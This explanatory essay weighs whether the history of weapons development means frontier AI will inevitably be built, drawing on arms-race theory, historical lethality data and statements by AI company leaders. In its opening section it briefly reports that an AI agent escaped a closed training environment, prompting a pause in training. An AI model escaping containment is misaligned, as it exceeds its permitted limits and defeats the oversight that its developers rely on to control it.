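# Does the History of Weapons Show That Powerful Technologies Always Get Built, and Can AI Development Be Restrained?

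## The argument from weapons to AI

People have improved weapons throughout recorded history, and in the twentieth century they knowingly built some that could destroy whole cities. Many conclude that if a technology confers enough power, someone will build it, and that objections at most affect who builds it first. In discussions of artificial intelligence, people use this argument as a reason to give up on restraint. Restraint means deciding not to develop, test, deploy or use a technology, or to do so later, when one could have gone ahead. A state that lacks the money or knowledge to build a weapon therefore shows no restraint by going without it.

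The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several of the companies that build these systems expect to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Slowing development would mean taking longer over each increase in capability, for instance by waiting to train a larger model until the last one has passed its safety tests. A halt would stop the development of more capable systems for a set time or until a condition is met, though people could still use existing ones. OpenAI has briefly done something like this on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

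### The steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People improved weapons although they knew the dangers.
2. They did so because a state that falls behind its rivals risks defeat.
3. The same pressure acts on AI: a company or state that holds back loses money, influence or security to one that does not.
4. So someone will build advanced AI, whatever anyone prefers.
5. So restraint is futile.

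Step 1 is true as it stands, but to support step 4 it would have to hold "always, or nearly always", which is much harder to show. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and technology, lists many technologies that governments and inventors delayed, abandoned or never began, including some that many people at the time thought inevitable. Maas also explains why step 1 seems stronger than it is. People remember the dangerous weapons that exist and mostly forget the ones nobody built, and when they do learn of one, they are tempted to assume it would never have worked.

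Maas concedes more on step 3. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology promised no profit until the very end of a long development, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. So a defender of restraint can accept much of the claim about competitive pressure and still reject the conclusion.

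The argument draws on an older idea, technological determinism. This is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of what people choose, and that this development determines the shape of society. "Hard" versions leave no room for choice once a technology appears, while "soft" versions allow that social conditions affect how people adopt it and what it does to them.

Historians of technology mostly reject the hard version of technological determinism. According to Smith (1994), in the thirteen-essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, those who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products, subject to democratic control. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, argues that military historians have mostly avoided the concept and can fall into determinist explanations without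 stating them, especially about "revolutions" in warfare.

This does not refute the argument from weapons, though, because step 2 rests on competition between people. Scholars have a separate name, military–economic adaptationism, for the idea that rivalry pushes societies towards whatever makes them strong. Even if a historian could trace every missile in an arsenal to a budget fight and a general's fears, the rivalry would still exist.

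### Four conclusions and six stages

"Inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- Someone will build the technology some day.
- Someone will build it soon.
- Everyone will have it.
- Delay achieves nothing.

People slide from one to another, but each needs its own evidence, and only the last makes restraint futile.

The claim that a technology will be built "some day" is almost impossible to refute because it sets no deadline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes such a claim in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability if research continues. This is compatible with very long delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, according to Verfassungsblog, and for centuries investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament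 had outlawed them. These cases show that a useful and feasible machine can fail to appear for a very long time, but they are poor models for restraint because fear of disaster played no part in either delay.

Building a technology also does not make it available to everyone. The atomic bomb is more than eighty years old, and most states do not have one. Delay can be worthwhile even if it does not prevent the outcome, and few people consider medicine pointless even though everyone eventually dies. The value of delay depends on what people do with the time. Ten more years would be worth having if they let researchers learn to control a system or let governments agree on inspections, even if someone built the system in the eleventh.

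Restraint can also act at six stages: idea, research, test, production, use and spread. A weapon may never get beyond an idea, as happened with Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb. A government may decline to fund research, forgo the tests needed to prove a design, or test a weapon but never manufacture it. It may keep a stockpile it never uses. It may also refuse to share what it has, which limits spread without reducing its own arsenal.

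Successful restraint at one stage of development is weak evidence that restraint will succeed at the next. Restraint at a late stage is easier to verify, because inspectors can find a factory or detect a nuclear explosion far more easily than they can find a line of research, but it leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who changes their mind. AI does not fit neatly into the sequence of research, testing and production. A large training run is both research and test, and it also completes most of production, since copying a finished model costs little compared with creating it.

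### Churchill, von Neumann and Joy

The first two steps of the argument are at least a century old. In September 1924 Winston Churchill, who had been Britain's munitions minister at the end of the First World War, published an essay on future weapons, *Shall we all commit suicide?*, in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine. His biographer Martin Gilbert judged that nothing else Churchill wrote in that period had as great an impact (quoted in Freeman, *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, 2010).

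Churchill described the campaign the Allies had been preparing for 1919, with thousands of aeroplanes to shatter German cities, a quarter of a million men advancing in vehicles, and a poison gas that only a secret mask could keep out. The armistice came first, so laboratories put their projects aside unfinished and war offices filed the results for later. But Churchill wrote of the campaign that "its ideas go marching along" (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023). Production had stopped, while research continued in every army. He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might destroy a block of buildings, and whether flying machines guided by wireless could carry explosives to a city without a pilot.

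He attributed this to rivalry. Nations that think their life is at stake will use any means to survive, and a side with an overwhelming scientific lead could enslave the other. This is very nearly steps 1 and 2, but Churchill did not go on to step 5. He ended with a plea to strengthen the League of Nations, which he considered feeble but the only road to safety. "Fifty Years Hence", another essay in the same collection, is similarly divided. Mankind "is moving too fast to stop", he wrote, because too many people depend on modern processes to stay alive. Some pages later he judged that it would be much better to halt material progress and discovery than "to be mastered by our own apparatus".

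The mathematician John von Neumann helped found game theory, and his computer played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. His article for Fortune magazine, *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), contains the most careful early case against banning dangerous technologies. He argued that the parts of science and technology are so intertwined that suppressing any one of them reliably would mean ending all technological progress. Useful techniques also lie so close to harmful ones that nobody can keep them apart for long. As evidence he cited military secrecy, which in his experience held for perhaps five years. This closeness creates "a competitive premium on infringement", so a ban would have to be enforced worldwide, and an authority strong enough to do that could exist only if states had already settled their quarrels. He also thought that prohibition went against the whole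 spirit of the industrial age, and that only a catastrophe that had already happened could change that.

The reason about enforcement has lasted best, and it is the direct ancestor of what people now say about AI. The one about the spirit of the age, which von Neumann thought the most important, looks weaker. Seventeen years later governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids the development of an entire class of weapons. They had no world government, and no biological catastrophe had forced their hand. (Whether every signatory kept the bargain is another matter.)

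His favourite example was altering the climate, which he expected people to be able to do within a few decades, for instance by spreading coloured matter on ice fields to melt them. He warned that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". No government has done this on the scale he had in mind. That hardly refutes him, since the power he imagined never quite became actual, but it does show that a technology can look imminent even to very well-informed people and still not arrive.

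Von Neumann did not think humanity was doomed. He wanted an end to war as an instrument of policy and, short of that, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He argued against restraint in research and invention, but almost none of his argument applies to restraint in how technologies are used.

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had helped design several microprocessors, argued in Wired (2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He saw no workable way to defend against them. He concluded that the only realistic course was to intervene at the stage von Neumann had ruled out, through "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

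Joy took the pressures seriously. He noted that the Manhattan Project, which began from fear of a German bomb, continued after Germany surrendered, although some of its physicists thought it should stop. The first test was close by then, and he attributed the decision to continue mainly to momentum. He also saw that companies seeking profit were developing the new technologies, whereas government laboratories had developed the old weapons. And he recognized that an arms race is very hard to end.

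Joy did, however, cite one precedent for restraint. The United States had given up developing biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions. It reasoned that these weapons take great effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so Americans would be safer if nobody created them. The case shows that a powerful state can decide a weapon is not worth having, but not that rivals will follow. Joy accepted that relinquishment would need verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement. For technologies with large civilian markets, he expected this to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He called the problem difficult but "not an unsolvable one".

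### What company heads say now

Joy's essay impressed Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei published his own long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay contains the plainest recent statement of the argument by the head of an AI company. Amodei writes that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company refrains, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries refrain, authoritarian countries will carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries otherwise without a means of enforcement. He rejects Joy's proposal of broad relinquishment as too pessimistic.

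Amodei combines two arguments. The first is close to hard determinism. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and perhaps from the first control of fire. This supports only the claim about "some day". The second argument, about companies and autocracies, is based on rivalry and depends on facts that could change, such as whether anyone can enforce an agreement.

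Amodei himself thinks delay can be useful. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks could hold the autocracies back for a few years, until they can make their own. Democracies could then use that lead to build more slowly and carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Amodei's essay as in effect a commitment to keep racing because others will go ahead regardless. The criticism has some merit, because a developer who announces that rivals will never stop gives those rivals one more reason to think the same of him.

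Other company heads take it for granted that superintelligence will arrive. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it "will be among the most important technologies in history" and that the best course is to deliver it to everyone. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, together with the claim that only they can keep the result safe. The story benefits these leaders because it excuses what they are already doing, but it could still be true.

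The clearest denial that superintelligence is inevitable comes from Zuckerberg's own company. On 22 November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people might lose control of it. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he also criticised a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry that presents superintelligence as inevitable. The two statements are consistent, because Wang was predicting what will happen if development continues as it is and denying that it has to continue that way.

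Denial commits a company to little while everyone keeps building, and Meta is still building. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they asked all the leading companies to commit to the same. They said their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They therefore accept step 3 and use it to argue for common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, so that careful companies do not fall behind. Under their plan, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that their post leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

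## How weapons have improved, and how that is measured

Step 1 of the argument from weapons is that people kept improving them. Few people dispute this, so the meaning of "improving" is rarely examined. Researchers have measured it in at least two ways: by counting the military technologies a society used, and by estimating how many people a weapon could kill in an hour. Both measures have risen enormously over the centuries, though not steadily. The share of soldiers who die in battle has not followed the same pattern.

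### Military technology before the Industrial Revolution

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues counted technologies across almost 10,000 years using Seshat, a databank of facts about past societies. They picked 35 areas of the world, each about 100 kilometres square, including Upper Egypt, the Paris Basin and the Big Island of Hawaii. For each area, they recorded who held it at the turn of every century from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. This gave them 373 independent societies, ranging from single villages to empires.

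The researchers answered 46 yes-or-no questions about each society's military technology and combined the answers into one score. The questions covered metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. A technology counted only if the society used it on a significant scale, whether the society had invented it or copied it.

Scores generally rose, but societies sometimes lost technologies for a time, and regions advanced at very different times. The leading regions were mostly in the belt of empires just south of the Eurasian steppe. After the fourth millennium BCE, these regions improved at a fairly regular pace, and latecomers then caught up in bursts.

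To find out why, the researchers tried to predict each society's score from conditions a century earlier. The best predictor by far was the society's own earlier score. The other predictors, with their standardised effects per century, were the spread of iron and cavalry (0.047), world population (0.039), cultural kinship with well-armed societies (0.037), closeness to the Silk Routes (0.027) and farm yields (0.020). The effect of farm yields did not hold up in every check. These effects look small because most of a society's technology carries over from one century to the next. When the researchers left out earlier scores and cultural kinship, the remaining factors still accounted for 72 percent of the variation.

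World population matters on a theory that the economist Michael Kremer helped develop. More people means more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. Existing technology also gives inventors more to build on. In symbols,

dT/dt = kNT

where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. The left-hand side is the speed at which technology grows, so doubling the population doubles the speed. The result fits this theory, although Turchin and colleagues accept that the real cause may be something else that grew along with population.

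Iron and cavalry added to rivalry between societies. Mounted archers from the steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which responded by learning to ride and adopting better armour, crossbows and walls. Each of these changes gave other societies a reason to adapt too.

The researchers also expected large, sophisticated states to have better weapons, since they have more resources and organise them better. They found no detectable effect of either size or sophistication. A society's contacts apparently mattered more than its own institutions. Around 300 CE, for instance, societies on the Arabian Peninsula adopted much of the Eurasian military package while they were still small, as trade brought them into contact with the Persian and Roman empires.

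This is decent evidence that rivalry spreads weapons, but weaker evidence that people always build whatever they can. Turchin and colleagues did not measure rivalry directly, and they leave the intensity of warfare for later work. They call their causal conclusions provisional. They counted copying and invention together, so their results are better evidence about whether a successful weapon spreads than about whether anyone will invent it. Their list includes only technologies that some society adopted, so a weapon that every society declined could not affect any score. Because the data are in hundred-year steps, a delay of several decades can go unrecorded.

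### Dupuy's lethality index

The databank study stops at the Industrial Revolution, just before the most dramatic improvements. For those, the classic measure comes from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who ran a military history organisation. The US Army commissioned the work, which appeared as the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Dupuy wanted a single number for a weapon's inherent capacity to kill or disable, whoever was using it. He obtained it by multiplying six factors:

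- the number of strikes the weapon can deliver in an hour
- the number of people each strike can hit
- the likelihood that a hit puts someone out of action
- a range factor, equal to 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards
- accuracy
- reliability

For tanks and aircraft he also multiplied by the square root of their speed and added something for their ability to survive hits.

For a sword, Dupuy assumed 100 blows an hour, each at one opponent, with one blow in five disabling. Every other factor is 1, so the sword scores 20. For a First World War machine gun, he assumed 16,000 shots an hour, a 0.8 likelihood that a hit disables, a range factor of 1.775, accuracy of 0.7 and reliability of 0.8. Multiplying these gives a score of about 12,700.

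| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---:|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (early firearm) | 10 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

From the sword to the one-megaton bomb, Dupuy's index rises by a factor of about 33 million. But early firearms score below the longbow, and even below the sword. Armies adopted them anyway, probably in part because a recruit could learn to fire an arquebus much faster than a longbow, which took practice from childhood. Dupuy's formula omits training. So even five centuries ago, soldiers could disagree about which of two weapons was better.

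The highest scores depend heavily on Dupuy's assumption that the soldiers hit by area weapons stand in a mass, one to every four square feet. The 20-kiloton bomb's score of 48 million is the number of people who could stand that close together within its blast area. He ignored heat, radiation and the means of delivery. He acknowledged that this was rough and described several of his values as arbitrary. The index is useful for comparing weapons under identical, ideal conditions, but real battles don't match those conditions.

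### Armies spread out

Dupuy knew that real armies react, so he took a typical force of 100,000 men in each of four wars, added up the scores of all its weapons and compared the total with the area the force occupied. The last column below shows his totals divided by his areas.

| War | Combined index (millions) | Area occupied (square miles) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
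| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 0.68 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 1.39 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 1.66 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 0.74 |

Between Napoleon and the Second World War, the force's theoretical killing power grew more than 230-fold, but the area it occupied grew almost as much, so its density fell from about 12,400 soldiers per square mile to 58. As a result, killing power per square mile was barely higher in 1945 than at Waterloo.

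In the two wars in between, commanders had not spread their troops out enough. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British soldiers advanced upright in carefully aligned rows, and 60,000 of them were killed, wounded or captured. The main volume of the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study estimates that armies typically took about twenty years after adopting a weapon to learn to use it fully, and that this lag had barely changed in a century. One sign that an army had learned was a sharp drop in its own casualties.

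American losses fit this pattern. In the Civil War, 21.3 soldiers per thousand were killed in action each year. The rate was 12.0 in the First World War and 9.0 in the Second, although the weapons were far deadlier. In *Dispersion versus Lethality*, Christopher Lawrence, who directs an institute named after Dupuy, argues from such figures that daily casualty rates fell because soldiers spread out, fought at longer range and made more use of cover, which outweighed the gains in firepower.

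The decline was uneven, however. Dupuy's own figures include the share of an army killed or wounded in a typical battle. For the losing side, it fell from 40 percent in the sixteenth century to 17 percent in the wars of Frederick the Great, then rose to 20 percent under Napoleon. The figure for Civil War armies is 14 percent. The figures for the world wars are about 20 percent, but they describe single days of intense fighting, so they are hard to compare with the rest.

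Dupuy also checked the index against actual battles. By that index, the Civil War rifle was more than three times as lethal as the flintlock musket. In the eight Civil War battles he examined, each rifle caused only 1.84 times as many casualties as each musket had in eight Napoleonic battles. Each cannon caused far fewer casualties than in the Napoleonic battles, because the rifle's longer range kept armies further apart. The average share of soldiers lost per battle was almost identical in the two sets of battles.

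A city cannot spread out to escape a nuclear missile the way an infantry company can spread out across a valley. Dupuy and his colleagues rejected the popular view that people always learn to cope with new weapons. They saw no evidence of "an immutable law of nature which applies to weapons". Nuclear weapons broke with the past on an unprecedented scale, and nobody could tell from earlier wars whether armies could adapt to them.

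### From bigger bombs to better aim

The largest nuclear explosions grew until 1961 and then stopped growing, although Dupuy's nuclear scores might have suggested that bombs would keep getting bigger. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 exploded with the energy of roughly 15 kilotons of TNT. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union detonated a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three thousand times as powerful, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. No one has set off a larger explosion since, although designers had proposed much larger bombs that nobody built.

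The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Energy from an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it can destroy a given target grows only with the cube root of the yield. The area destroyed grows with the square of that distance, and so with the yield to the power 2/3. Dupuy's scores follow this rule. The one-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield of the 20-kiloton bomb but scores only 13.6 times as high, which is 50 to the power 2/3.

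For a hardened target, such as a missile in a concrete silo, it matters much more how close the bomb lands. The usual measure of miss distance is the "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. The standard formula for a warhead's effect on such a target is

K = Y^(2/3) / C²

where Y is the yield and C is the circular error probable. The top of the fraction is proportional to the area the warhead can destroy, and the bottom to the area over which warheads scatter.

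If engineers halve the miss distance, C² falls to a quarter and K quadruples. Because K is proportional to Y^(2/3), they would have to multiply the yield by 4^(3/2), or 8, to get the same improvement from a bigger bomb. Cutting the miss distance to a tenth raises K as much as increasing the yield a thousandfold.

K is not itself a probability. If R is the distance at which a warhead can destroy the target, the chance that one reliable warhead succeeds is about

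P = 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²)

When R and C are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Halving the miss distance raises it to 94 percent, as does using a bomb eight times as powerful, which doubles R. Further improvements add little against that target.

In round numbers, a 300-kiloton warhead that typically misses by 120 metres has about ten times the K of a 9-megaton warhead that typically misses by 1,200 metres, despite having one-thirtieth of the yield. The smaller warhead is also light enough for one missile to carry several. From the 1960s onwards, the nuclear powers put much of their effort into accuracy, partly because of the physics and partly because of the interests of armed services and contractors.

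Dupuy's index included accuracy for guns but not for nuclear bombs, so replacing the larger warhead with the smaller one would count as a step backwards on his scale. The change was clearly an improvement for attacking a silo, but a government that only wanted to be able to destroy a large city had little need of it.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has again changed how weapons are improving. Small attack drones carry modest explosives, but their pilots can use them to find and hit individual soldiers. A crew that launched four drones an hour at soldiers 10,000 yards away and never missed would score about 17 on Dupuy's formula, less than a sword. Weapons score higher on the formula if they can hit many people at once, but armies have spread out over the past century and soldiers now rarely crowd together on the battlefield.

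Drones nonetheless appear to be killing and wounding very large numbers of soldiers, based on Ukraine's own figures. Ukrainian attack drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between the start of 2026 and late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). In November a single branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff put total Russian losses that month at a record 68,104 killed and wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. These numbers come from one side in the war, so they are better evidence of scale than of exact totals.

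Drones may also have raised the share of casualties who die. In Dupuy's study, one soldier was usually killed for every 3.5 wounded, so about 22 percent of casualties died. Commanders now estimate that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties are killed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*.

Still, not all of the increase is due to better weapons. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) links the rise to more intense Russian operations ahead of peace talks. The fall in daily casualty rates has not clearly reversed either. Losses of 68,000 in a month come to about 2,270 a day, less than one percent of an army of several hundred thousand. But this fighting goes on every day, unlike the occasional pitched battles of Napoleonic armies, and at November's pace Russia would lose more than 800,000 soldiers in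 a year.

Drones also have weaknesses. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 when Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November. Drones can also be poor value against armour. Reynolds and Watling (2026), in *Measuring Lethality*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, give the example of a $1,500 drone. If it takes 45 to 60 of these to knock out a tank, the attack costs $67,500 to $90,000 and occupies whole teams for several hours. One soldier with a guided anti-tank missile could do the job in about 30 seconds.

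The same study describes an operation in which cheap and expensive weapons worked best together. In September 2025 Ukrainian forces wanted to destroy three hardened targets, each requiring six guided rockets. Russian air defences would have stopped about 70 percent of the rockets, so the Ukrainians would have had to fire 60. Instead they first sent 118 drones at $2,500 each to suppress the defences, then fired 18 rockets, all of which got through. At the prices Reynolds and Watling give, this cost roughly a third as much as firing 60 rockets. The drones alone would probably have done no damage to the targets.

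Reynolds and Watling conclude that lethality is "contextual, not absolute", and warn against expressing it as a single number. They were responding to a 2025 British defence review that called for a tenfold increase in the army's lethality and also recommended working out how to measure it.

### What remains of the first step

Weapons keep improving in a limited sense. Over centuries, societies in contact with armed rivals have tended to adopt weapons that were better at some job they wanted done, and their rivals have copied those weapons or found ways to counter them. But battles have not become deadlier in step with weapons, and people have not pushed every kind of destructive power as far as it would go. Explosive yield, for example, rose for sixteen years and then stopped rising. This shows that a steep trend can end while rivalry continues, but it is poor evidence of restraint, since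 the nuclear powers had found something they wanted more.

Step 4 of the argument is the prediction that someone will build one particular technology, but the long record of improvement in weapons supports only the prediction that rivals will keep improving something. Anyone who argues from weapons to superintelligence therefore needs a separate reason to think that states and companies will want superintelligence in particular, and will not settle for AI that is better in some other way.

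## Why rival states build weapons that leave both less safe

Step 2 of the argument from weapons is that states keep arming because a state that falls behind its rivals risks defeat. Two governments that would both be content to leave things as they are can still arm against each other for decades and end up poorer and in more danger than when they started. Social scientists understand fairly well how this could happen, but they agree much less about how often it does.

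### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so each has to provide its own defence. Measures that make one state safer often make its rival less safe, and the rival then responds in kind. This is called the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard account of it. Jervis compares states with householders. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but a state that fears invasion usually buys weapons that it could also use to invade.

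Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position "half correct". Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot how much Germany had to lose at sea.

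The process runs roughly like this:

1. One state adds weapons because it is unsure what its rival will do.
2. The rival can see the weapons but not the motive. Even if it trusts the present government, it cannot know who will govern next.
3. The rival adds weapons too.
4. The first state knows that it meant no harm, so it takes the response as a sign of hostility and adds more.

The last step involves a mistake governments could avoid. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should be reminded of the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that logic, Soviet alarm could only mean that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

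Jervis thinks that leaders who understand the dilemma can avoid some needless conflict, but he also warns of the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could settle. A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is frightened or greedy.

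### What makes the dilemma milder

The dilemma is less severe for a state that can safely wait. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, could let an aggressor show itself before responding. Austria, surrounded by strong powers and afraid that revolutions abroad would spread, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Americans disagreed in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

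Jervis gives most weight to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Defence has the advantage when territory is easier to hold than to take, and this affects how much rivals spend. Suppose a state spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If the neighbour can cancel the threat with $50 million of fortifications, the first state can restore its position for $25 million, and each later response is also half the size of the one before, the two states will spend about $200 million in total before they stop. If each response has to be larger than the one before, the spending has no natural stopping point.

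The balance also affects whether striking first is an advantage. European leaders before 1914 thought it was, largely because Bismarck had won his wars quickly and easily. They therefore armed heavily, fixed their alliances in advance and hurried to mobilise when a crisis came. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, each side would have rushed to its own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

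If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. Forts, for example, can't be used to invade. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours did, which made it harder for an invader to use them and harder for Russia to supply an army attacking in the other direction. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to attack Israel in 1973, because they covered its advancing troops. Still, most countries at the interwar talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

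Jervis combines the two features to get four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive arms look alike | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and striking first pays. | The dilemma is weaker, and peaceful states can often be secure together. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| Defensive and offensive arms look different | Peaceful states need not alarm one another, but aggression can succeed. Preparations for it give some warning. | The safest world. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

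Europe before 1914 was close to the most dangerous world as its leaders saw it. Jervis thinks it would have been the safest world if they had understood their own technology. He isn't quite consistent, since he also writes that nobody could have told offensive from defensive arms in Europe for most of that period. But the case shows that leaders act on their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense, which may be wrong.

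This is also the theory's main weakness. Lin-Greenberg notes in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, that people misjudge the balance all the time. Between the world wars, practitioners disagreed about whether attack had the advantage, while historians now say it did. The definitions can also become circular. If a weapon counts as offensive because it rewards striking first, then saying that offensive weapons encourage first strikes explains nothing. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Lin-Greenberg quotes, rejected the whole approach, arguing that "policy makes war, not types of weapons". Gray is surely right that no weapon starts a war by itself, but Jervis needs only the weaker claim that weapons affect how much a peaceful government risks by holding back.

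### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker, best known for his work on the mathematics of weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began trying to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race has two of them:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the amounts of arms that two states hold, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those amounts grow. The term ky is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms, and −ax is the slowdown caused by the cost and fatigue of maintaining its own. The constant g is the first state's grievance, which leads it to arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative g represents goodwill. The second equation describes the rival in the same way.

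The arms race settles down if

ab > kl

In words, the drag on the two sides has to outweigh their reactions to each other. The simplest example is two identical states, with a = 1, g = 1 and the same k. When both have the same level of arms, x, each side's arms grow at the rate (k − 1)x + 1. If k is below 1, growth stops when x = 1/(1 − k).

| Reaction to the rival (k) | Level at which each side's arms settle |
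|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | They never settle |

Raising the value from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies both arsenals by five, although neither side has any new grievance. Above 1, each increase in arms provokes more new arms than the drag removes, so both arsenals grow without limit. No real state can keep building forever, so something outside the model must eventually stop the race.

Adding a third state to a stable pair can start an arms race. If two states react to each other with strength k = 0.6, their arms levels settle at 2.5 each. If three states each react that strongly to both of the others, the total reaction is 1.2 and their arms levels never settle. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair among them is stable.

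Goodwill doesn't guarantee safety either. If k is still 1.1 but g is −1 instead of 1, so that both sides are well disposed, there is a tipping point at 10. The sides disarm completely if both start below it and race if both start above it. An observer who saw only the race might easily conclude that one side was aggressive. Richardson thought people often made this mistake, and that much of what they blamed on aggressive intentions was "really only defensiveness".

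Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces his figures. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The best-fitting line puts k − a at about 0.73 per year, well into the unstable range, and the tipping point at about £195 million. Spending above that point was roughly £4 million in 1909, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, slightly more than doubling each year. Richardson concluded that goodwill between the alliances, which he linked to their trade, would have been just enough to offset £195 million of arms spending, and that in 1909 they were already slightly above that level.

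The fit is very close, but he was fitting a line to four points. Smith also points out that different causes can produce the same curve. Spending would grow exponentially if each country's arms industry kept expanding at home, or if both sides were reacting to a third country. Later researchers have tried to estimate the equations for many pairs of rivals, and most surveys of their work find only limited evidence that any stable version holds. India and Pakistan were among the better cases, since their military spending from 1962 to 1997 looked more like action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

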